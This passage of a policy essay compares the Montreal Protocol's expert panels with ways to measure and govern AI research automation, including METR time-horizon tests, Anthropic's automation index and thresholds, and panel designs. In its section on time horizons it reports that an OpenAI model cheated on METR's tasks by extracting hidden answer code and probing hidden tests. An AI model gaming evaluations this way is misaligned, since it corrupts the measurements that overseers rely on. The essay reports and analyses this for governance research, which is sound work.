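The differences between industries are more informative. While electronics firms were abandoning the solvent CFC-113, the refrigeration and air-conditioning industry increased its use of ozone-depleting chemicals from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990, even though the 1987 treaty treated all uses of CFCs alike. Falkner argues that solvents made up a tiny part of the value of a computer, and that electronics firms did not depend on the chemical industry for their success. Refrigerator makers worked closely with their chemical suppliers and waited for them to provide a substitute. This is good evidence that the treaty and the panels cannot on their own account for how quickly industries gave up these chemicals.

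It also leaves open the possibility that technology came first and governments merely followed. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by comparing research on CFC substitutes with research on molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. Anything that affected chemical research in general, such as a recession or a change in patent law, should have affected both groups. Dugoua found that after governments signed the Protocol, patents on the substitutes increased by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500 per cent.

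In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, a revised version of which is in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Dugoua (2025) contrasts this result with the game-theoretic prediction that countries agree only when agreement is cheap. In Dugoua's account, the first agreement made the next one cheaper. This need not contradict Pielke's point about the 1980 patent, because a company can know how to make a molecule well before it can sell it. In 1988 DuPont still expected to need about five years to test its substitutes for toxicity and build the plants. Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, called the whole issue "a chicken-and-egg situation".

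Dugoua's comparison cannot show what the assessments contributed, though. The Ozone Trends Panel reported six months after the signing, and the treaty's panels began work seven months after that. The increase in patents therefore combines the effects of the first limits, new science and the expectation of tighter limits.

### Where advice and decisions parted

The Parties' choices are most revealing where they differed from the advice, or where governments with the same advice wanted different things.

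In London, governments chose to end CFCs in 2000, five years before the date in Mostafa Tolba's summary. In its own report, which Falkner quotes, the technology panel was more optimistic and expected technical progress to make complete elimination likely before 2000. Governments still took a risk by relying on methods that nobody had yet identified, but they went beyond the experts' advice by much less than the five-year gap suggests.

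The governments then argued over whether the deadline should be 1997 or 2000. Falkner, relying on the American negotiator Richard Benedick, writes that the United States and Japan preferred 2000, while the European Community wanted 1997. Hoechst had already announced that it would stop producing CFCs by 1995, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was feasible. The positions of the governments' leading companies can explain this disagreement, but the reports cannot, because all these governments had the same ones.

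DuPont's change of position a year later is better evidence that the scheduled assessments had an effect. In January 1990 the company testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such warnings. In October 1991 it adopted 1996 as its own date for CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) attributed the decision to findings by UNEP and WMO that ozone loss was advancing faster than expected. This time the findings came from the treaty's own review. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the government would seriously consider earlier dates because of the same data, and thirteen months later the Parties agreed on 1996. But substitutes had also improved in the meantime, which may have made the date easier for DuPont to accept.

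Methyl chloroform is evidence against the view that producers' interests alone explain the tightening. Chemical companies lobbied in London to keep it out of the treaty and failed. The technology panel had concluded that users could eliminate 90 to 95 per cent of ozone-depleting solvents by 2000, and electronics firms were showing in their factories that this could be done. Because their own customers were giving up the solvent, producers found it hard to argue that it was indispensable.

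The producers did much better with HCFCs. In London, governments set only a voluntary aim of ending them by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. Before the Vienna meeting of 1995, the technology panel judged that a phase-out by 2015 was technically feasible but would cost too much, because equipment already in use would last well beyond that date. The Parties then allowed a small supply for old equipment until 2030. Falkner sees this as a victory for the chemical companies and their customers, and Greenpeace said much the same at the time. But the decision also followed the expert advice. Because the advisers and the producers wanted the same thing, we cannot tell from the outcome which of them the governments were listening to.

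Two later decisions suggest that limits do not simply follow scientific findings. The Parties brought forward the phase-out of methyl bromide in 1997 without a new scientific assessment, and they argued about HFCs for seven years after the main projections appeared.

### The National Research Council's verdict

The National Research Council judged each panel's influence separately in 2007. It found that the scientific assessments had "decisive influence over the policy debate" and helped change some participants' positions. It considered the 1985 assessment essential to breaking the deadlock. It credited the technology panel with "substantial influence" on decisions and with improving the technology as well as assessing it. For the effects panel, it found "no evidence that the substance of these products ever mattered in policy debates", before or after 1987.

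Calling the scientific panel "decisive" is probably too strong. The Council cites Parson and Benedick on the deadlock, so it is not an independent check on Parson's view. Its own history of the 1987 agreement also credits changes in international politics and the support of American industry, and it describes the later cuts as "led by private industry". Benedick told the Senate that when governments signed the Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole did not fit the models and might still have had natural causes (Benedick (2005)). A scientific assessment can still help to end a deadlock without settling the science.

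The verdict on the effects panel is easier to accept if we read it narrowly. Governments cared about skin cancer, and Barrett's claim that the benefits far exceeded the costs depends on it. But they had already accepted the link between ozone loss and skin cancer before the panel began work. More precise estimates of damage to plankton or plastics would not have settled the choice between phase-out dates of 1996 and 2000. The Council looked at eight assessment programmes and did not claim to be exhaustive, so a closer search might still find a delegation that used the panel's figures.

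The Council's account of the technology panel's later years may matter most to anyone who wants to copy the panel. Its early success depended on a "precise alignment" between what companies wanted to know and what the Parties needed to decide. As those interests diverged, the panel found it harder to attract enough experts. The panel also left costs out of its early technical judgements, which helped it get started. That worked because innovation soon made the substitutes affordable, and the Council warned that assessors of other problems could not count on the same luck.

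### What the assessments can take credit for

These explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes suggest, because they account for different things. Trade restrictions and the Fund help explain why countries joined and stayed. They can't explain why the CFC phase-out date moved from 2000 to 1996, since neither changed much between the London and Copenhagen meetings. But they made it expensive for a reluctant Party to leave when the date moved. Company interests account well for the differences between chemicals, industries and governments. New findings about ozone account for the timing of several changes that governments and companies made together. Litfin's argument is the hardest to test, since almost any decision involves some description of the problem. Her best example is the chlorine curves, which let negotiators compare dates without agreeing on exactly how much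 ozone would be lost.

Science alone does not seem to have determined policy, since the Parties dealt with HCFCs and methyl bromide differently from CFCs. Unless Dugoua's comparison is badly mistaken, governments also did more than approve what industry was about to do.

The order of events also limits how much credit the treaty's panels can take. In March 1989, while the panels were still preparing their reports, the European Community decided to ban the main CFCs by 2000. President Bush announced the same goal the next day, provided that safe substitutes were available. Without the panels, the United States and western Europe would probably still have ended most CFC use by about 2000. The panels deserve more credit for bringing the CFC phaseout forward from 2000 to 1996 and for the earlier end of methyl chloroform, but even this credit is limited because many firms would have stayed ahead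 of the London schedule anyway.

Archival records could settle some of the remaining questions. If DuPont's papers contain a plan for a complete phase-out dated before 15 March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel gave the company an occasion to announce a decision it had largely made. If the papers show that managers were still preparing to defend the 50 per cent cut, Haas has a much stronger case. The instructions that governments gave their delegations before Copenhagen would show whether officials changed their target date after reading the 1991 reports or after meeting their chemical companies. For HCFCs, the technology panel's working papers from 1994 and 1995 might show who first argued that a 2015 phase-out would cost too much.

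Without needing anyone's private papers, researchers could also collect the dates on which companies announced that they would stop making or using each chemical. They could then check whether the announcements cluster in the months after the reports of 1989, 1991, 1994 and 1998, allowing for new national laws and leaks of the panels' drafts. If the announcements are spread evenly, or cluster just before the reports, the panels were mostly recording decisions that their members' employers had already made.

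## Measuring AI research automation well enough to set a threshold

To attach duties to AI research automation, governments would need a figure they could use much as negotiators used the chlorine curves. Most candidates come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The values change quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. In November, it told investors that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its own threshold for a doubling.

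### The warning of September 2026

Someone developing a new AI model has to choose an idea, write the code, run the experiment, interpret the result and decide what to try next. AI systems took over much of the coding first. As they take on the other steps, the pace of the work depends less on how many people a company can hire.

On 28 September 2026 a large group of researchers warned that automating AI research could sharply accelerate AI progress. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their argument. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced systems today. A company can run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, which could add the equivalent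 of millions more. The copies would help build better successors, expanding the effective workforce again. In such an "intelligence explosion", years of progress would take months or less.

The group cites Anthropic's report that AI did 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level supervision, and OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete tasks that would take staff days. Both are evidence that automation is well advanced, but they are much weaker evidence for an explosion, which depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than improvements become harder to find. The group claims only "preliminary evidence" that the feedback from AI improving AI would overcome these diminishing returns and the bottleneck of tasks that are hard to automate.

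Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimated a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He relied on public information and called this a reluctant view. Even if he is right about the date, the successor might be only slightly better than its predecessor.

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a more ordinary interpretation, in which some observers compare AI tools to modern programming languages, which spared people from writing machine code but left them in charge of the work. Some evidence from Anthropic supports this view. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, under which speeding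 up one part of a process makes the next slowest part the bottleneck.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found no significant limits that would prevent further progress. This finding counts against the ordinary interpretation, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication.

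### The share of code written by AI

Anthropic said in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that engineers merged, or accepted into the company's software, in May. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Neither figure measures research. A model may write a hundred lines of code where a person would have written ten, and its share of the code could reach 100 per cent even if deciding what to build took as long as before.

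Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before 2025 (Kwa, 2026). All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Much depends on whether code can replace other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. A commenter on Kwa's note worked out that even instant code could then only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase would be possible only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time.

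So researchers are probably using easily produced code in place of other work, perhaps by testing ten versions of an idea when they would once have thought harder and tested one. Some of the code may also be longer than necessary, or useless. Substituting code for other work could speed up research, but padding would not, and counting lines of code cannot distinguish the two.

### The share of research led by AI

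In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

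Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3 and none had reached AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

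Using Claude as the judge is the obvious weakness. A separate grader prevents one copy of the model from marking its own answer, but two versions of Claude may share blind spots about what counts as leading. Anthropic also has reasons to err in either direction, since a high score would help sell its product and a low one would postpone awkward questions about safety. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its key metrics.

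The steep rise may also exaggerate the change. If a person used to check Claude's work on a task every hour and now checks it once a day, the task may move from AL3 to AL4 and count in full. Many tasks could reach AL4 within a few months after fairly small improvements in each.

Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. A common list would make companies easier to compare. But the ratings are Epoch AI's best judgement, and its staff cannot observe much of the work being rated.

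### From a share of work to a speed-up

It would be easy to assume that a company with 26 per cent of its research led by AI works about a quarter faster. The calculation is simple enough if the steps of a project have to follow one another. If AI removes all the time spent on a share *s* of the project, the time left is 1 − *s*, so:

Speed-up = at most 1 / (1 − *s*)

Automating 26 per cent of the work would speed up research by a factor of at most 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, so a project that took 100 days would take at least 74. The limit is 2 at 50 per cent and 10 at 90 per cent. The last few tasks to be automated add the most speed, so a company could automate much of its research before its pace rose dramatically.

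However, *s* is a share of time, while Anthropic's index gives a share of work. A common kind of task may take minutes and a rarer one weeks. People also spend time supervising the tasks that Claude leads. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August, and presumably no person would ever have had time for some of that work. Automating it saves nobody any time, although it may still improve the research.

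The index also does not measure time saved at AL3, where most of the work now falls. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The table's percentages of time are illustrative, except for the 26 per cent and the 64 per cent (90 minus 26), which are taken from Anthropic's shares of work.

| Assumption | Time left | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-led tasks took 26% of the time, and AI removes all of it | 74% | 1.35 |
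| The same, but supervision uses up half the saving | 87% | 1.15 |
| AI-led tasks took only 10% of the time, and AI removes all of it | 90% | 1.11 |
| As in the first row, and AI also halves the time for another 64% of the work | 42% | 2.38 |

Anthropic's figure is consistent with every row, so a government could not tell from the index alone whether research had become 10% faster or more than twice as fast.

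Timing researchers with and without AI would be more direct. METR has run controlled trials of this kind with software developers, but they broke down because developers now rely on AI so much that they refuse to join the group that has to work without it (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

The remaining option is to ask people how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls and interviews in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of the productivity gain probably doesn't translate into faster model improvement, and people are probably also poor judges of their own speed. When METR (2026) reviewed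 Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected to the small sample and the framing of a similar staff survey, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

### The length of task an AI system can complete

METR's best-known measure uses test results rather than people's impressions of AI. METR gives a system more than 100 coding tasks that take a person anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results, it estimates the system's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the system succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long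 the system can keep running. A system with a ten-hour horizon might need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts.

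| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. If a treaty had set a threshold at 40 hours, roughly a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under the first rule and above it under the other two.

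The usual rule is the most sensible of the three, because a model that copies the answer has not done the task. But the rule may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task without the shortcut. Discarding these attempts removes the results for several of the longest tasks, which explains why the range is so wide.

Even without cheating, the tasks have become too short to measure the newest systems. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. The measure is also based on software tasks with a clear definition of success, so it may reveal little about whether a system can choose a promising experiment. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work that nobody checks.

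### The overall acceleration of progress

A government worried about an intelligence explosion cares most about whether AI itself is improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure this. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined data on computing power and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

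They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model. The index uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, much as exam boards do to compare candidates who sat different papers. According to hugobowne's page of notes on the institute, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public ones.

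METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence as well, it judged that the pace had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

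Few people had expected such a large speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR itself warned that the figure could mislead. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on those than on research that nobody can grade. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9. If a more typical earlier rate was 13 points, the factor is less than 1.5. The index also records a faster pace only after a company has built the models that show it.

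Readers also have to take much of the result on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

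That reasoning is plausible, but a company with something to hide would offer it too. METR's independence reduces the worry that the company is concealing something. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and does not charge for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to the models.

### The thresholds that companies already use

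*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that either a model or a trend can trigger the automation threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. To trigger it, a model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that.

The second route is a doubling of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline pace, and the definition has several further conditions:

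- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

The policy stresses that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Staff could work twice as fast and still wait for the same computers.

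The conditions rule out some false alarms, but words such as "plausible", "substantial" and "likely" leave the company a great deal of discretion. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic said in its public risk report that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's own indicators.

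A measurement with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "less than 2" was accurate but gave readers very little information. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. After the newer assessment came out in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by then.

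On 9 November, Anthropic stated in its documentation for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. A day later, it stated in its filing for a stock market listing that the company had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns one model and the second a trend. But Anthropic did not name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

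Acting on a forecast is reasonable when measurements arrive late. In an earlier version of the filing, the company admitted that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until it was over. But a company's private expectations are much harder for outsiders to dispute than an existing measurement, which they can ask to see.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to its own plans, such as recording critical development work so that AI can search it for threats from people and AI systems, and testing more thoroughly whether its models behave as intended. It does not require the company to stop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated automation threshold among the policy changes since the previous report, so the company can change the threshold that applies to it.

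OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR judged, without relying on the time horizon, that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it. METR cited other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, neither of which suggested that the model was far ahead of its rivals.

Company thresholds of this kind fall short of what most specialists say they want. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce it, and that companies should not set thresholds alone. Many also expected conflicts of interest, because a company may underestimate a risk to stay below a threshold. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so its results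 may overstate support for them.

### Whether any measure could work like equivalent chlorine

Overall acceleration, the ratio between two rates of progress, comes closest. Like equivalent chlorine, the single figure for chlorine and bromine, it is unaffected by an error that changes every value by the same proportion. If Anthropic's index overstated every gain by 20 per cent, both before and after October 2025, the acceleration would still be 1.9.

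An error that grows over time does not cancel out. If companies increasingly train their models on tasks like those in the index, recent progress will look too fast compared with earlier progress. This resembles the problem with the bromine weight, which changed how one gas compared with another.

Governments could settle the disputed baseline by convention, as scientists did when they chose the 1980 level for chlorine. One option would be March 2024 to October 2025, the period METR used. The choice would matter more than it did for ozone, because with a slow baseline a doubling is easier to reach and the duties would start sooner.

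Acceleration is much less useful than chlorine levels for comparing proposals. The scientific panel could project chlorine levels for every proposed phase-out date, but nobody has a comparable model of AI research. If a government proposed to cap AI-led research at 50 per cent of the total, no one could confidently calculate how much slower progress would be in 2030. Acceleration is also less closely linked to harm. More chlorine reliably destroys more ozone, whereas faster progress might be dangerous or fairly safe, depending on what the systems can do and how well people control them.

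The largest difference is that monitoring stations could detect CFC-11 even when a factory made it in secret, whereas a company's internal research leaves no such trace until it releases a model. Outsiders can test released models, but the results give a late and incomplete picture. Based on public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that Anthropic had made one jump in the spring of 2026 and then returned to its old pace. The estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 only when METR included the company's recent unreleased models.

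Computing power is the closest equivalent to an air sample that outsiders can check, because it requires large buildings, specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Some of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed liked thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, since outsiders can verify them. Others warned that companies could evade them, and the experts widely agreed that computing power is an imperfect proxy for risk. It may be an even poorer proxy for research automation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so a government that watched only computing power would have missed it.

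## Designing a standing panel for AI automation thresholds

Suppose governments chose overall acceleration as their measure and set the automation threshold in a treaty at a doubling of the pace. They would still have to decide what happens when an expert panel estimates that the pace has doubled. The ozone treaty offers limited guidance here because its panels' findings never triggered a duty. If the scientific panel reported that chlorine was rising faster than expected, the report did not by itself change any country's legal limit. The Parties used it in a decision they had already scheduled, where they either chose a new phase-out date or kept the old one.

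With an automation threshold, governments would agree on a duty but leave its starting date open. Someone would then have to declare that the threshold had been reached, and the companies concerned would have a great deal of money at stake in that decision.

### Advising, certifying or revising

An **advisory panel** would copy the ozone arrangement. It would report the share of AI research done by AI systems, and governments would meet to decide how to respond. Governments could join at little risk because they would still make every decision. But they could also choose to do nothing, just as the ozone Parties have taken no action on limiting feedstock emissions.

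A **certifying panel** could also trigger duties. Governments would fix the threshold and the duties in advance, and the duties would begin when the panel found that a company had crossed the threshold. This would save time because the bargaining would already be over, but it would expose the panel to disputes about measurement. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, is a doubling, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. A panel would certify on that estimate if the treaty used only the central figure, but would have to refuse if the treaty required the whole range to lie above 2. The experts will end up choosing the standard of proof unless governments set it.

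A **revising panel** could also move the threshold within set limits, say between 1.5 and 2.5 times the old pace, without a new negotiation. There is a good argument for this, because measures of AI become outdated quickly and METR's tasks are already too short for the newest systems. But the ozone Parties did not delegate even a limited power like this, and they kept methyl bromide's old ozone-depleting potential after the scientific panel had lowered its estimate. An American court refused to enforce even the Parties' own conditions on methyl bromide exemptions, so a figure changed by experts alone would presumably carry even less legal weight.

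| Design | Who starts the duty | Likely delay after a finding | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | Governments, at a meeting | Months or years | Governments may do nothing |
| Certifying | The panel, under an agreed rule | Days or weeks | The panel has to settle disputes over measurement |
| Revising | The panel, which may also move the threshold | Days or weeks | States may reject a rule they never voted on |

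The best compromise seems to be a panel that certifies when a company has crossed a threshold, with fairly light duties at the first one. Crossing it might only oblige the company to report more and admit outside evaluators, so a mistaken finding would do little damage. Certification at a higher level could require governments to meet within a few weeks and vote on stricter duties, such as the "speed limit" on capabilities that GovAI lists among its options. The panel could revise how it measures automation, but governments would still decide what level of automation crosses each threshold.

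### What exists in December 2026

World leaders have already proposed something close to this. On 21 September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Under that wording, crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting.

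The call is non-binding and names no threshold, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its 22 original signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by late November.

Britain and France did sign a second text on 9 November. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. The developers also promised to build ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". That phrase matters because research automation takes place inside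 companies well before a product is on sale. The declaration has no numerical threshold and no body to decide whether signatories have kept their promises.

At a summit in Barbados two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His technology envoy had already said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will come during his successor's term.

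Two scientific bodies already serve as advisory panels. One is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to give governments a shared base of evidence. It first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety.

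In September the UN panel followed with a brief on loss of human control. *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, reports that the panel urged governments to act before scientists could explain in detail how such accidents might happen. If that account is right, the UN panel gives more direct policy advice than the ozone treaty's technology panel, whose terms forbid it to recommend policy.

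The older body produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a British summit in 2023. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts in writing the 2025 edition, advised by nominees of 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. Bommasani considers the report the best summary of evidence available for AI policy. But he argues that the same group should not also try to forge a scientific consensus, since the summary alone takes more than a hundred people many months. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two bodies are less independent of each other than their separate origins suggest.

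In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

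Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company, have the best view of research automation. In October Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These evaluators can publish their findings but cannot stop a project. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the OpenAI assignments as concerning the behaviour of models and the safeguards around them. None of the assignments is to measure how fast AI is speeding up OpenAI's research.

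The people behind these efforts have mostly looked to models other than the ozone panels. Neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration mentions the ozone treaty. Støre compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Bommasani draws on the IPCC and notes that the UN's AI panel does too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points to climate change and biodiversity. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

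The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and the IPCC summarises climate research, but unlike the ozone treaty's expert panels, neither feeds its findings into a scheduled vote that can tighten a limit for every member without ratification.

### Members and conflicts of interest

The ozone treaty's technology panel recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs and, for its first assessment, excluded the companies that made them. AI research lacks this division between users and makers because Anthropic and OpenAI build, use and sell automated researchers. As a result, most of the people who understand the technology work for the companies that a threshold would bind.

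A panel could recruit some of its members from outside the AI companies. Independent evaluators and university researchers understand the measurements. Cloud providers know how much computing their customers use, and banks or hospitals that buy AI systems have a strong interest in their reliability. But none of them knows as much about how AI research is done as a company's own researchers. Guterres has encouraged experts from the leading laboratories to engage with the UN panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). These experts could also engage with a threshold panel without becoming members.

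Whether company employees should vote depends on what the panel does. The ozone rules allowed a manager from a chemical company to co-chair a committee on chemicals, as long as he disclosed his job. That was tolerable because the committee only gave advice and also included users of the chemicals. A certifying panel would be closer to a court, and few people would trust a ruling on Anthropic from an employee of Anthropic or of its main rival. Company staff should be able to give evidence and answer questions, then leave before the vote.

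Shares are a bigger problem than salaries, because a single finding could change a company's value by billions of dollars. Anthropic already requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A less visible conflict remains, because evaluators who criticize a company this year may want its permission to return next year. The panel could remove this conflict by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all large developers.

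### Access to confidential data

Most panel members would not need to see a company's secrets. A small team could work on site and give the panel an estimate, its range and a list of what the team could not examine.

METR's terms at Anthropic are a reasonable template for the panel. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the architecture of the models. Anthropic may not veto their conclusions and can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Even so, the redactions to METR's autumn assessment left outsiders unable to check much of it.

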